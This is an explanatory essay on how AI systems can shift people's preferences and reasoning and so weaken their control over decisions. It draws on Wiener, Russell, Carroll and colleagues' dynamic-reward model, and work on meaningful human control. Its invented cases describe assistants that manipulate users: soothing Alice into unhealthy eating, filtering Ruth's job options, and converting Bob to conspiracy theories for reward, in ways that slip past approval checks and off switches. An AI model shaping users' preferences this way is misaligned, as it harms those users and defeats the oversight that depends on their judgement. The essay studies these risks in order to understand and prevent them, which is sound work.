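# How AI Systems That Shape Human Reasoning and Preferences Can Weaken Human Control over Decisions

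## The problem of control when the person changes too

The control problem in AI is how to ensure that capable AI systems act on human objectives and remain correctable by people. Most writing on it concerns whether a system has the right objective and whether anyone can stop it if it does not. Both safeguards depend on people, who choose the objectives and decide when to intervene. But AI systems also affect how people reason, what they want and what they choose. A person may therefore approve every step a system takes and still come to want something they would not otherwise have wanted.

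### The purpose put into the machine

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that a machine people have built must always remain subject to them. As a counterexample, he cited programs that learned to play checkers and could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. He worried more about speed, because a machine may finish a task long before anyone understands how it did so, and by then criticism comes too late to matter. For example, the owner of a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output may go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

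Wiener also saw that a working off switch would not be enough, because human action depends on feedback. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who cannot stand up because he receives no signals about his body's position. Similarly, the operator can intervene but lacks the information that would prompt him to do so.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, restated the problem in *Human Compatible: AI and the Problem of Control* (2019). He uses "standard model" to mean the usual way of building AI, in which people define an objective and the machine does the rest. In a passage quoted in a review by AI and Faith, he argues that this works only if the objective is sure to be complete and correct, or if people can easily reset the machinery, and that neither condition will hold as AI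 becomes more powerful. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) adds that a machine can cause disaster without developing purposes of its own, if it is highly competent and the people instructing it cannot say completely and correctly what they want. He proposes building machines that remain uncertain about human preferences and learn about them from human behaviour.

### What the picture leaves fixed

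People undo a wish only if they regret it. A person who makes a wish to a genie objects to the result because he still wants what he originally wanted and sees that he got something else. Wiener's factory owner does the same when the bills arrive. Both can recognize the mistake because what they want hasn't changed.

The standard model assumes that human objectives stay fixed while the machine works and that the machine cannot influence them. This assumption is harmless in chess, where nothing a program does on the board can alter what counts as checkmate. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) calls it the static-preference assumption and observes that existing methods represent what people want by a single unchanging reward function, the numerical score that developers train a system to maximise.

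A preference here means a person's ranking of outcomes or options at a given time, and people revise these rankings throughout their lives. (A value is a deeper, more lasting principle by which a person judges both outcomes and their own preferences.) Russell points out that newborn infants lack the rich preferences of adults, so a person whose preferences never changed would hardly be an ideal to aim for. But these changes make it hard for a machine's designer to decide whether the machine should serve the person as they are in 2022, the person they will be in 2035, or some average of the two.

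Russell also points out that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences "in directions that make them easier to satisfy" by subtly influencing their surroundings. He notes that this problem is familiar in human society, where culture and propaganda shape what people want so that they will comply with those in power. A change in preferences that results from interaction with an AI system is called a preference shift, whether or not the change is bad.

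### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues illustrate the problem with two versions of a story about an invented character called Alice. In the first, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant can't follow both instructions. It could hold Alice to her earlier wish or respect her freedom to change her mind.

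This part of the problem is old, and would also arise if the assistant were a friend with a good memory. Carroll and colleagues compare it to weighing different people's preferences against one another, except that here the people are Alice at different times. The assistant did nothing to change her mind, so her new request is at least genuine evidence of what she wants now.

In the second version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, sets aside her original request, and supports a routine of unhealthy meals. Alice ends up genuinely content, but at the time of her request she might have found this outcome horrifying and regarded the assistant's influence as manipulation.

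The usual safeguards would all appear to work. If the developers ask Alice whether the assistant serves her well, she says yes. If they give her a working off switch, she doesn't want to press it. If they compare the assistant's conduct with her latest instructions, they find no disobedience. Each check relies on Alice's present judgement, which the assistant has helped to form. In the first version, the developers can learn something about Alice from her approval, but in the second, her approval partly reflects the assistant's influence.

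The example shows that an assistant could behave this way, but not that any assistant on the market does. It also leaves open how much of the change in Alice is objectionable. If her worries about her health had been groundless, soothing them would have been kind, and her satisfaction might have looked much the same to the developers. The difficulty does not make help impossible, and Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people generally manage to help one another acceptably without a settled theory of how to serve someone who is changing.

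Wiener gave an example close to the second version. He wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. In ancient times, he thought, the clever Greek slave of a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes. Wiener did not describe how, but advice is one plausible means. A master who relies on his slave's advice can still give all the orders while the slave supplies the reasons for them.

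### The systems in question

Alice's assistant combines several kinds of technology that will recur, and each can be described briefly.

- **Reinforcement learning** is a method of training by trial and reward. A system takes an action, observes what happens and what reward follows, and adjusts its behaviour so as to collect more reward in total. If a person's reactions affect the reward, then the person is part of the environment that the system learns to act on.

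- **A recommender system** selects which posts, videos or products to show each user, usually on the basis of what that user and others have done before. Some recommender systems use reinforcement learning. In those, Carroll and colleagues explain, the reward is generally engagement such as clicks, so the user's state of mind at each moment supplies the score.

- **A large language model** is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict the next word in a sequence of text. With further training it can answer questions, hold a conversation and carry out tasks. Such models are the basis of today's chatbots and AI assistants.

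- **Training on human feedback** is one common form of that further training. People rate or compare a model's responses, and a second model learns to predict which responses people will prefer. Developers then use those predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning, so that the language model comes to produce responses that people would be expected to rate highly.

Recommender systems and training on human feedback use measurable reactions, such as clicks and high ratings, as a proxy for what people want. These reactions are easy to count and often reflect a preference. But a system can raise its score either by learning what a person already likes or by changing what the person likes, and the score alone is not enough to tell which has happened.

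Russell believes that such changes are already under way on social media. In *Human Compatible* he argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will do better by making users more predictable than by showing them what they like, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a reader of the book accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system could do this but doubted that current ones do. The reader argued that changing people is hard, so any gain from it would probably be indistinguishable from noise, or small compared with the gain from showing users things they already want to click on. The post also distinguishes changes in preferences from changes in information. Someone who discovers a new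 video channel will click on its later videos, but may still want the same sorts of things as before.

This objection is fair. Evidence that a system changes preferences should show a change in what people want, not only in what they click or choose. A reply to the post pointed out that Facebook had at least experimented with deep reinforcement learning to adjust its notifications, which suggests that the system did some planning beyond the next click. Such planning could create an incentive to alter users' preferences, but experiments are needed to show whether a system succeeds in altering them.

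### Three things people can lose control of

"Loss of control" most often means losing control of an AI system. Russell quotes Alan Turing, who said in Manchester in 1951 that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) survey more recent definitions and find that most also concern control of the AI. One of them, from Somani and colleagues (2025), describes situations where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with potentially catastrophic results. Chin and colleagues consider such work essential, but they distinguish losing control of AI from losing control of what people ultimately care about.

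People can also lose control of their own decisions. Control over a decision is the ability to set one's own attainable goals, revise them, and reliably act to reach them. Alice's assistant stayed under human oversight and would have stopped if ordered to. She still chose her own dinner every night, but if she lost something, it was her say in whether eating well should remain one of her goals.

Finally, a society can lose control of its institutions. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) use the term gradual disempowerment for a process in which economies, cultures and states drift away from human preferences as AI displaces people step by step. This can happen without any single system seizing power or any person being misled.

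Control over one's own decisions, the subject here, affects the other two kinds of control. People can correct an AI system only if they notice a problem, recognise it as one and decide to act. If an overseer has come to judge the system's work by the system's own account of it, the means of correction may exist but go unused. Institutions also depend on the decisions of voters, customers and officials, so a shift too small to matter in one person could matter a good deal if a widely used system caused it in millions. Institutions in turn affect people's control over their own decisions, because companies and governments determine which systems people use and what those systems optimise.

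People disagree about whether humans should control AI systems at all. Chin and colleagues cite Nyholm (2022), who argues that self-control is usually good but control over others, as in slavery, is not, and that some forms of control over AI may therefore be undesirable. The case for keeping control over one's own decisions does not depend on the outcome of that dispute or on the arrival of very powerful machines. Chin and colleagues argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that systems far below superintelligence can cause this loss.

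An AI system can weaken a person's control over a decision in four main ways, and any of them could have played a part in Alice's case. Training can reward a system for changing what people want, as it rewarded her assistant for calming her. The assistant's arguments and how it presents them can also change her judgement, even if nothing in training favoured that result. Alice might let the assistant reason for her and accept a verdict on her diet that she has not examined. Finally, she and the assistant can influence each other over time, as it adapts to her approval, she grows used to its answers, and each small shift makes the next one easier.

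## What it takes to be in control of a decision

Alice chose her own dinner every night, so explaining what she lost requires a definition of control that covers more than the moment of choice. Chin and colleagues complain that writers on loss of control seldom define control. They propose that a person or group is in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A goal is a state of the world that they want, or a set of such states, any of which would satisfy them.

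These qualifications rule out some cases. Nobody controls whether they travel faster than light, because the goal is impossible, or whether they win a fair lottery, because they cannot do it reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either, because it will happen whatever they do. Chin and colleagues let context determine what counts as "plausible" and "reliable", since a trip to the moon was an implausible goal for most of history but became plausible in the twentieth century.

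They also state the idea as a function. Let *g* be a goal and *s* a system, meaning whatever someone uses to reach the goal, including their own abilities. Then *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes" if *g* is plausible and *s* can reliably bring it about, and "no" otherwise. Someone is in control of a particular goal *g* if they have some *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". To be in control overall, they must also be free to choose *g*. An AI assistant could therefore leave a person in control of a particular goal while weakening their control overall, by supplying both the goal and an excellent system for reaching it.

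### Four conditions and one job offer

Chin and colleagues draw on cybernetics and management theory to set out four conditions for being in control of a decision. An invented example shows how they work. Ruth, a chemistry teacher, wants a job that leaves her evenings free to look after her father. Her AI assistant finds and ranks vacancies, drafts her applications and answers her questions about employers. It doesn't send an application or accept an offer until she clicks a button.

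Ruth must be able to set and reset her goals. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, with ideals at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below. For Ruth, caring for her father is close to an ideal, leaving teaching is a strategic goal, and applying to a certain laboratory this week is an operational one. People often fail at lower goals, and they keep control by replacing a lower goal to save a higher one. If no laboratory hires her, Ruth can ask her school for part-time hours. But suppose the assistant mentions salary and promotion so often that she begins to rank jobs by them and no longer considers part-time teaching. She accepts a well-paid job with late shifts. Nobody forced her to take it, but she has stopped revising her plans to serve her higher goals, such as caring for her father.

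She also needs a working control loop, in which she senses her situation, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses the result. Whoever makes the decisions needs a good model of the surroundings, which for Ruth means knowing what the jobs are like. Her assistant can break the loop at any point:

- **Sensing:** it leaves out vacancies with no stated salary, including most of the part-time ones, and Ruth chooses sensibly among the rest.
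- **Deciding:** it ranks the jobs, and she adopts the ranking without comparing them.
- **Intervening:** it drafts a letter saying that she is happy to work evenings, and she sends the letter unread.

Even a working loop fails if it lacks what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, which is enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances arise. A heating system that copes with an ordinary winter may fail in a blizzard. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, what a system can do, from effective variety, what it will do in practice. Suppose an employer changes the hours after Ruth's interview and demands an answer by six o'clock. She could telephone and negotiate, but if the assistant has handled all her correspondence, she may have forgotten how, which is a loss of intrinsic variety. If it shows her only two buttons, "accept" and "decline", she may not think of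 negotiating, which reduces her effective variety. The assistant could also overwhelm her by forwarding two hundred vacancies a day.

Finally, the lower goals must align with the higher ones closely enough that pursuing the lower goals helps achieve the higher ones. Chin and colleagues imagine a delivery company that pays drivers a bonus for scanning parcels at the right address, and a driver who scans the parcels but then keeps them. Similarly, Ruth's assistant might use interviews as a proxy for success, but employers with unpopular evening shifts will interview almost anyone. The assistant could get her plenty of interviews for these jobs, and she would accept the best offer that results.

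Ruth makes the final click every time. Her arrangement is close to level five on a ten-level scale of automation devised by the engineers Sheridan and Verplank. At that level, the computer selects an action and carries it out if a human approves. The scale doesn't measure what the person approving understands. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) describes how people who supervise automated systems lose track of the situation, let their skills decline, and trust a system more the longer it has performed well. The paper cites the US Army's Patriot missile system, which fired on friendly forces. The army found that the system's operators commonly lost awareness of what was in the air.

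The conditions overlap, as Chin and colleagues acknowledge. Ruth's neglect of part-time work is a failure to reset a goal, but it is also a misalignment between her job search and her reason for searching. The conditions are therefore more useful as a checklist for finding faults than as a way to classify them. Because the definition leaves reliability to context, it helps to locate a failure but does not measure how much control Ruth has left.

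### Acting against one's own values

A different definition comes from researchers who needed one they could apply to transcripts of single conversations. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, define a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentic to their values, or their actions are out of line with those values. A conversation with an AI assistant is disempowering to the extent that it moves the person in any of these directions. (They used the definition to look for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with the assistant Claude.)

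Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might persuade this person that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, leaving them with a false belief. Or the person might know about the species but yield, without noticing, to the view that economic needs should come first, which makes their value judgment inauthentic. Or they might understand the forest and want to protect it, but be short of time and ask the assistant to draft their public comment. If the comment misstates their position, only the action has gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues add "or vice versa" to the first two cases, since an assistant that wrongly convinced someone that scrubland was precious forest would disempower them just as much.

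The two definitions agree on much of Ruth's case. The missing vacancies give her a false picture of the market, and the unread letter misrepresents her. They disagree about whether control requires being able to get what one wants. Sharma and colleagues describe a person who values lasting friendships, sees their social life accurately and works at it, but whose friends have moved away or have other priorities. They count this person as empowered, while Chin and colleagues' definition implies that the person lacks control of that goal because they cannot reliably achieve it.

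Chin and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues also disagree about lost skills. For Chin and colleagues, a skill is part of a person's capacity, so losing it can reduce control before anything has gone wrong. They cite three randomised trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant that the experimenters then withdrew without warning. These people then solved 57 per cent of the test problems on fractions, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant. Sharma and colleagues say that their definition of disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. In their view, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered unless the lost skill was integral to seeing the world accurately, judging it by their own values or acting on those values.

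The two definitions are closer than they look. Chin and colleagues also accept that people can lose some skills without harm if new ones leave them with more capacity overall, as when matches replaced rubbing sticks together. Sharma and colleagues consider more than outcomes, since they say that what matters for the person with distant friends is "the capacity to sense, evaluate, and respond". But the two groups would still judge Ruth differently on the day before the employer changes the hours, if she can no longer negotiate but has not yet needed to. Chin and colleagues can say that her control has already shrunk, while under Sharma and colleagues' definition she may not have been harmed yet. A warning system should probably use Chin and colleagues' definition, because Ruth may have signed the contract by the time she counts as harmed under the other.

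Neither definition easily accounts for a change in a person's highest ideals. Chin and colleagues treat a shift in goals as a loss of control when the new goals are unattainable or threaten higher ones, as when extreme content draws someone who wants a fair and peaceful society into an extremist group. But if an assistant changed a person's highest ideals, and every lower goal changed to match, all four conditions could still hold. Sharma and colleagues measure judgments against the person's own values, which gives no clear answer if those values have changed. Both definitions rely on something in the person staying the same, and choosing which earlier or later version of the person should supply the standard is a separate question about which changes are legitimate.

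### Following reasons that the system helped to form

Another account of control came from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments called for "meaningful human control" over lethal force because having an operator present does little to ensure control. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains that the operator may know only what the system reveals, has little time, and can be biased by how the system presents information. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes a similar point about systems that work at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

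*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of meaningful control on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person is responsible for an act if the process behind it is the person's own and responds to reasons, so that strong reasons to act otherwise would usually have changed the act. The paper derives two necessary conditions for control over a machine from these requirements.

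**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. They explain it with conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. Their example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had learned to detect snow, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them. Its answers were right, but it was not tracking the difference between the animals, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

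**Tracing** means that at least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may hold them responsible for those effects.

*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies together with its controllers' reasons, intentions and goals. Suppose Ruth's assistant spends a month teaching her to care about salary and then finds her well-paid jobs. If she had cared about her evenings instead, it would have found jobs that left them free. The assistant tracks her reasons well by this definition, but its behaviour and her reasons may vary together because it follows her, because she follows it, or both.

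A further test would separate these cases by changing only what the assistant emphasises, keeping the facts about the jobs and Ruth's father the same, and checking whether her reasons change. If they do, her reasons partly track the assistant. This test goes beyond the conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set. A change in her reasons would not prove that anything improper had happened, because a human careers adviser may have a similar effect. But it would show that the assistant's compliance with her current reasons is weak evidence that she is in control.

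Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that the process be the person's own seems well suited to this problem. It excludes psychological manipulation, subliminal persuasion, strong nudging and brainwashing, where, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven put it, behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to the agent's. But when they turn this requirement into tracing, they require understanding from only one person somewhere in the chain. An engineer at the company might know exactly how the assistant steers people towards salaries and accept responsibility for it. That would satisfy tracing without giving Ruth any more control over her decision.

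Their account leaves open whose reasons are relevant, so one could reply that Ruth's earlier reasons are, but the account does not require this. They accept that a system can be under meaningful human control even if it follows the reasons of designers or legislators rather than those of its operator, and that such a system may pursue bad goals. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, argues that people who call for human control often don't say what it is for, and that its purpose should shape the institutions. If the purpose is to find someone answerable for Ruth's job search, tracing it to the engineer may be enough. Protecting her say over her own life requires applying the ownership test to her reasoning as well.

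### One cognitive system or two

All these accounts treat the person and the AI system as separate. Tsamados and colleagues make the separation less sharp by treating control as something people and AI systems produce together as a team. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) goes further and proposes treating the person and the AI as one cognitive system.

Gutoreva and colleagues start from the extended-mind thesis, the philosophical view that a person's thinking can include the tools they think with as well as their brain. They argue that writing and calculators took over memory and arithmetic, but generative AI also gathers evidence, weighs alternatives and recommends a conclusion. They borrow the term "System 0" for the filtering and framing that AI does before a person's quick intuitions (System 1) or slow deliberation (System 2) begin. If Ruth never sees the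 part-time vacancies, she can't consider them, however carefully she thinks about the others. Ordinary oversight therefore comes too late, and they conclude that misalignment is a property of the person and the AI together. They propose co-regulation, in which the person and the AI constrain each other by design.

Gutoreva and colleagues consider three objections. The first is that cooperation requires partners with real intentions, whereas AI systems produce their output by statistical processes. The researchers reply that they are describing how the partnership functions and affects people, which does not depend on whether the AI has intentions. The second is that existing research on automation already recommends suitable levels of automation and well-calibrated trust. The researchers answer that these remedies assume the human can return to the role of supervisor, and that this assumption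 fails once the tool has changed the ways of thinking the human would use to supervise it. The third is that people and AI adapt in different ways and at different speeds, so theories of human coordination do not apply to their partnership. The researchers respond that people often coordinate well even when their contributions are very unequal.

Their reply about automation is the most persuasive, because it raises a problem that Ruth's final click cannot fix. The reply about unequal contributions is weaker, because two people who contribute unequally may both have a stake in the result, but only Ruth will be at work when her father needs her if she takes the wrong job.

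Gutoreva and colleagues say that nobody has directly validated the framework. They concede that its main concepts are hard to measure and that the integration they describe may occur only with sustained use or for certain tasks and people. Without experiments, they write, the framework "remains descriptive rather than explanatory". System 0 also has no direct empirical support yet.

They suggest that how closely a person and an AI are coupled could be measured by the mutual information between their decisions over repeated interactions. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one sequence of decisions reduces uncertainty about the other. It is symmetric, so a high value could mean either that the assistant has learned Ruth's tastes or that she has adopted its tastes, and this difference is crucial to the question of control. They also suggest comparing what people conclude with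 what the AI suggested under matched conditions, which could reveal more if experimenters varied the suggestions.

The proposal is a useful reminder to study what Ruth and her assistant do together. It is less useful for deciding whether Ruth is in control, because the pair could set goals and reach them reliably even if she had little part in setting them. Answering that question requires considering the person separately from the assistant.

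### Whether people ever had control, and whether they should want it

Some writers doubt that there is any control to lose. Chin and colleagues cite Lee (2021), who argues that people never had it, and Watson and Brezovec (2025), who call control a collapsing fantasy. Watson and Brezovec hold that societies and political systems reproduce themselves by their own logic, and that an outsider can disturb such a system but cannot command it. They think the outsider should aim for "attunement" instead.

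This is a good argument against absolute control, an idea Chin and colleagues also reject. No goal is certain of success, no control loop is perfect, no system can meet every disturbance, and anyone who relies on others gives up some power to them. But Chin and colleagues point out that attunement involves observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, which is much of what they mean by control. If nobody is ever in control, we also cannot describe the difference between Ruth reading all the vacancies and Ruth reading only the twelve she was shown.

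A version of this doubt applies to preferences. Ruth's wish to care for her father may have come from her upbringing, which she did not choose either. Fischer and Ravizza, whose theory underlies meaningful human control, are compatibilists, meaning they hold that people can be responsible for what they do even though their actions have causes. In their view, control depends on whether the process that produced a decision responds to reasons and belongs to the person. Ruth can therefore have more or less control over her decision even though she did not choose the desires behind it. The objection does show that a complaint about lost control needs a comparison, such as with what she would have seen, wanted or been able to do without the assistant.

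Nyholm raises the other doubt, which is whether control is always worth having. Chin and colleagues report that he separates self-control from control over others and treats control as having several dimensions, since it can be direct or indirect, and robust or fragile. Vacek (2023) replied that limited yet considerable control over AI systems is desirable.

Nyholm's distinction does little to weaken the case for control over one's own decisions, because such control is much closer to self-control than to mastery over someone else. Ruth can decide how to spend her evenings without having mastery over her assistant. But a person can be fully in control of a decision and still act wrongly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, and they conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control and the attack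 is a crime.

A person might also do better with less control in some cases. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, a review of the literature, found 59 passages that endorsed meaningful human control as a guiding principle, 103 that took no position and six that criticised it. One critic argued that in some medical emergencies the patient's good might require letting robots act without such control. In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) consider having AI control humans in security work, where people decide under stress with limited information.

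Giving up control in one place can preserve it in another. Chin and colleagues cite Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which more control in some areas tends to mean less in others, and give the example of a shepherd who moves a flock with a dog's help instead of directing each sheep. Ruth might likewise let her assistant write every letter so that she has time to visit the workplaces. When Alice first asked her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, she similarly gave up some freedom at dinner for the sake of her health. People who delegate in this way can stay in control as long as they can still tell whether the delegation serves its intended goal, and can take the task back if it does not.

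## How training can reward a system for changing what people want

Many commercial systems have a score to maximise, such as clicks, that depends on what the user does, in addition to the goal the user gave them. People who delegate a task usually assume that the system works only towards their goal.

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, treat this as a control problem in which the software is the controlling agent and the user is the controlled one. They start from the standard formula for how a rational agent chooses:

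EU(*a*, *s*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) × U(*a*, *s*′)

In situation *s*, a person calculates the expected utility, EU, of each possible action *a* by multiplying the probability P of each outcome *s*′ by its value U and adding the results. They then take the action with the highest EU. The same formula describes the software, except that its outcomes are the user's actions. Real people and software lack the time and information to do the full calculation, so both rely on shortcuts.

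Each means of control that Burr and colleagues list acts on a different part of the user's decision. Coercion removes actions or attaches conditions to them, as when a site makes people watch an advertisement before a video. Deception misleads the user about what an action will lead to, as clickbait headlines do. In trading, the software offers something that raises both the user's utility and its own score, such as a film that the user enjoys and therefore clicks on. Nudging doesn't change the payoffs but exploits the user's mental shortcuts, for instance by preselecting an option.

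These four methods change what the user does on one occasion. Burr and colleagues add second-order effects, in which long use changes P or U. Repeated exposure to certain content may change someone's beliefs about what most people think, and repeated rewards may produce an addiction that changes what they value. In Alice's case, U changed, since she came to care less about eating well.

Nobody has to plan such a change. Burr and colleagues point out that technical writing often conflates making recommendations relevant with making people click. Their list shows where software can act on a person, but showing when a change in U would raise the software's score requires a model in which U can change.

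### A model of changeable preferences

Carroll and colleagues, who told the two stories about Alice, built such a model. They adapted the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of reinforcement learning, which has one fixed reward function. Their version is the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or dynamic-reward model for short, and it has five parts:

- *S* is the set of possible states of the outside world.
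- Θ is the set of possible cognitive states of the person. Each cognitive state, θ, includes whatever affects the person's judgements at the time, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A* is the set of actions that the AI system can take.
- *T* is a rule that gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
- *R* is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to the system for taking action *a* in state *s* and bringing about state *s*′.

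Because *T* covers cognitive states, the system's actions can change the person. Because *R* is a family of reward functions, the person can judge the same event differently before and after the change. They can also judge what should happen to another version of themselves. For example, a sober person may have firm views about whether a friend should let them have their car keys once they are drunk.

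A change in θ, a person's cognitive state, is not always a change in what they fundamentally want, because θ also reflects their beliefs and feelings. Carroll and colleagues explain that current methods for learning a reward function from people's behaviour cannot cleanly separate what someone wants from what they believe or feel. If someone refuses breakfast because they have just eaten, a crude method might record a new preference.

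A policy, π, is a rule for which action to take in each situation. Let π₀ be the policy of always doing nothing. Over *n* steps, the person passes through cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁, and the probabilities of these sequences under π₀ form the inaction baseline. A policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities. A training objective creates an influence incentive if, for every policy π* that achieves the best possible score,

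P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁ | π*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ₋₁ | π₀)

The objective creates no influence incentive in this sense if at least one best-scoring policy leaves the person on the baseline. The baseline includes changes that people would go through by themselves, so a system that stopped someone from growing out of a habit would also be influencing them.

The definition counts any difference from the baseline, however small. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a more recent proposal, measures how far a policy moves preferences from where a baseline policy would have taken them, because it focuses on large or rapid shifts. Both approaches need a baseline, which can be hard to specify. A news feed has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that the default they chose for one is somewhat arbitrary.

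### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues apply the model to an invented user called Bob. At each step, an AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original views. The original Bob gives the system 10 points for doing nothing and −100 for exposing him to conspiracy theories. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, Bob gives it 100 points for exposing him to more and −100 for doing nothing.

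Suppose that the developers score each step by Bob's preferences at that step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. The first exposure earns −100, because the original Bob is still the judge. Every later exposure earns 100. The totals are as follows:

| Number of steps | Always do nothing | Always expose Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

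Over *n* steps, doing nothing earns 10*n* and exposing Bob earns −100 + 100(*n* − 1), so exposure earns more over three or more steps. Stopping later would earn less than continuing, because Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, would give that step −100. Like Alice, he approves of what the system does from the second step onwards.

Carroll and colleagues argue that defending this result because Bob ends up more satisfied, at 100 points a step instead of 10, assumes that scores from different times can be added together and that a point from one version of Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. They also consider whether the original Bob should have objected more strongly, with a penalty that grows with the number of steps. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in response, and the two versions could keep countering each other with larger numbers indefinitely.

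Carroll and colleagues give another example in which both versions of a person object to the influence. In the original state, the person gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, and in the changed state they give 25 and 20. They stay in the changed state only while the system keeps influencing them. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15 points, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours influence even though the person never prefers it. This is a serious problem for the view that real-time reward simply serves people as they are at each moment.

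Influence can also be welcome. Carroll and colleagues apply the numbers from Bob's case to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to work out, which she dislikes while tired but wants once energised. The two cases are mathematically identical, yet most people would be far less troubled by Diana's new enthusiasm than by Bob's. An incentive to influence people is a reason to examine a system, but judging whether the influence is objectionable requires information that isn't in the numbers.

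### Why influence pays over long periods

Bob's result depends on the chosen numbers, but Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general one. It applies to cases with a finite number of states. The person has only two cognitive states, θ₀ and θ₁, and starts in θ₀. The outcome of every action is certain. The person moves to θ₁ only if the system takes a particular influencing action in a state it can reach, and can never move back.

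Let *r̄*(π, *s*, θ) be the average real-time reward per step that policy π earns in the long run, starting from state *s* and cognitive state θ. Theorem 1 concerns cases where some policy π satisfies

*r̄*(π, *s*₁, θ₁) − max *r̄*(π′, *s*₀, θ₀) > ε

Here *s*₀ is the starting state, *s*₁ is the state immediately after the influencing action, and ε is a positive number. The maximum is over all policies π′ that never influence the person. By the theorem, when the condition holds, real-time reward creates an influence incentive for any sufficiently large number of steps. If the system can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one, then over a long enough period every best-scoring policy changes the person.

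In the proof, the system may lose reward during the steps it takes to reach the influencing action, but this loss is fixed. After that, it receives on average at least ε more reward per step than any policy that leaves the person alone. Over *h* steps, this advantage eventually exceeds ε*h*, which outweighs the fixed loss when *h* is large enough.

The theorem doesn't cover Bob's case because he returns to his original views whenever the system does nothing. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, since the system could earn an average of 100 points a step from Bob the conspiracy theorist and only 10 from the original Bob.

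The condition is easy to meet in theory, because it only requires a version of the person who is easier to please. But the theorem doesn't give the number of steps needed, and for a real person that number might be larger than any company plans for. The theorem also describes the best possible policy, which training may never find. Some researchers therefore recommend training systems over short periods, although some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, can be rewarded in a single step.

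### Which preferences current methods score by

Whether a real system has an incentive to influence what people want depends on which version of a person's preferences is used to score it. Developers rarely choose this version explicitly, because they assume a single fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues work out which version different training methods use by default.

Because engagement depends on the user's state of mind at each moment, a recommender that learns from it by reinforcement learning in effect maximises real-time reward:

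Σ *R*(θₜ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

Here *t* is the number of the step, and the sum runs over all the steps. This is the objective that favoured converting Bob.

Training on human feedback works differently, because people rate a response after reading it. If the response changes their mind as they read, the changed mind does the rating. Carroll and colleagues compare this to scoring the whole sequence by the person's final cognitive state:

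Σ *R*(θₙ; *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

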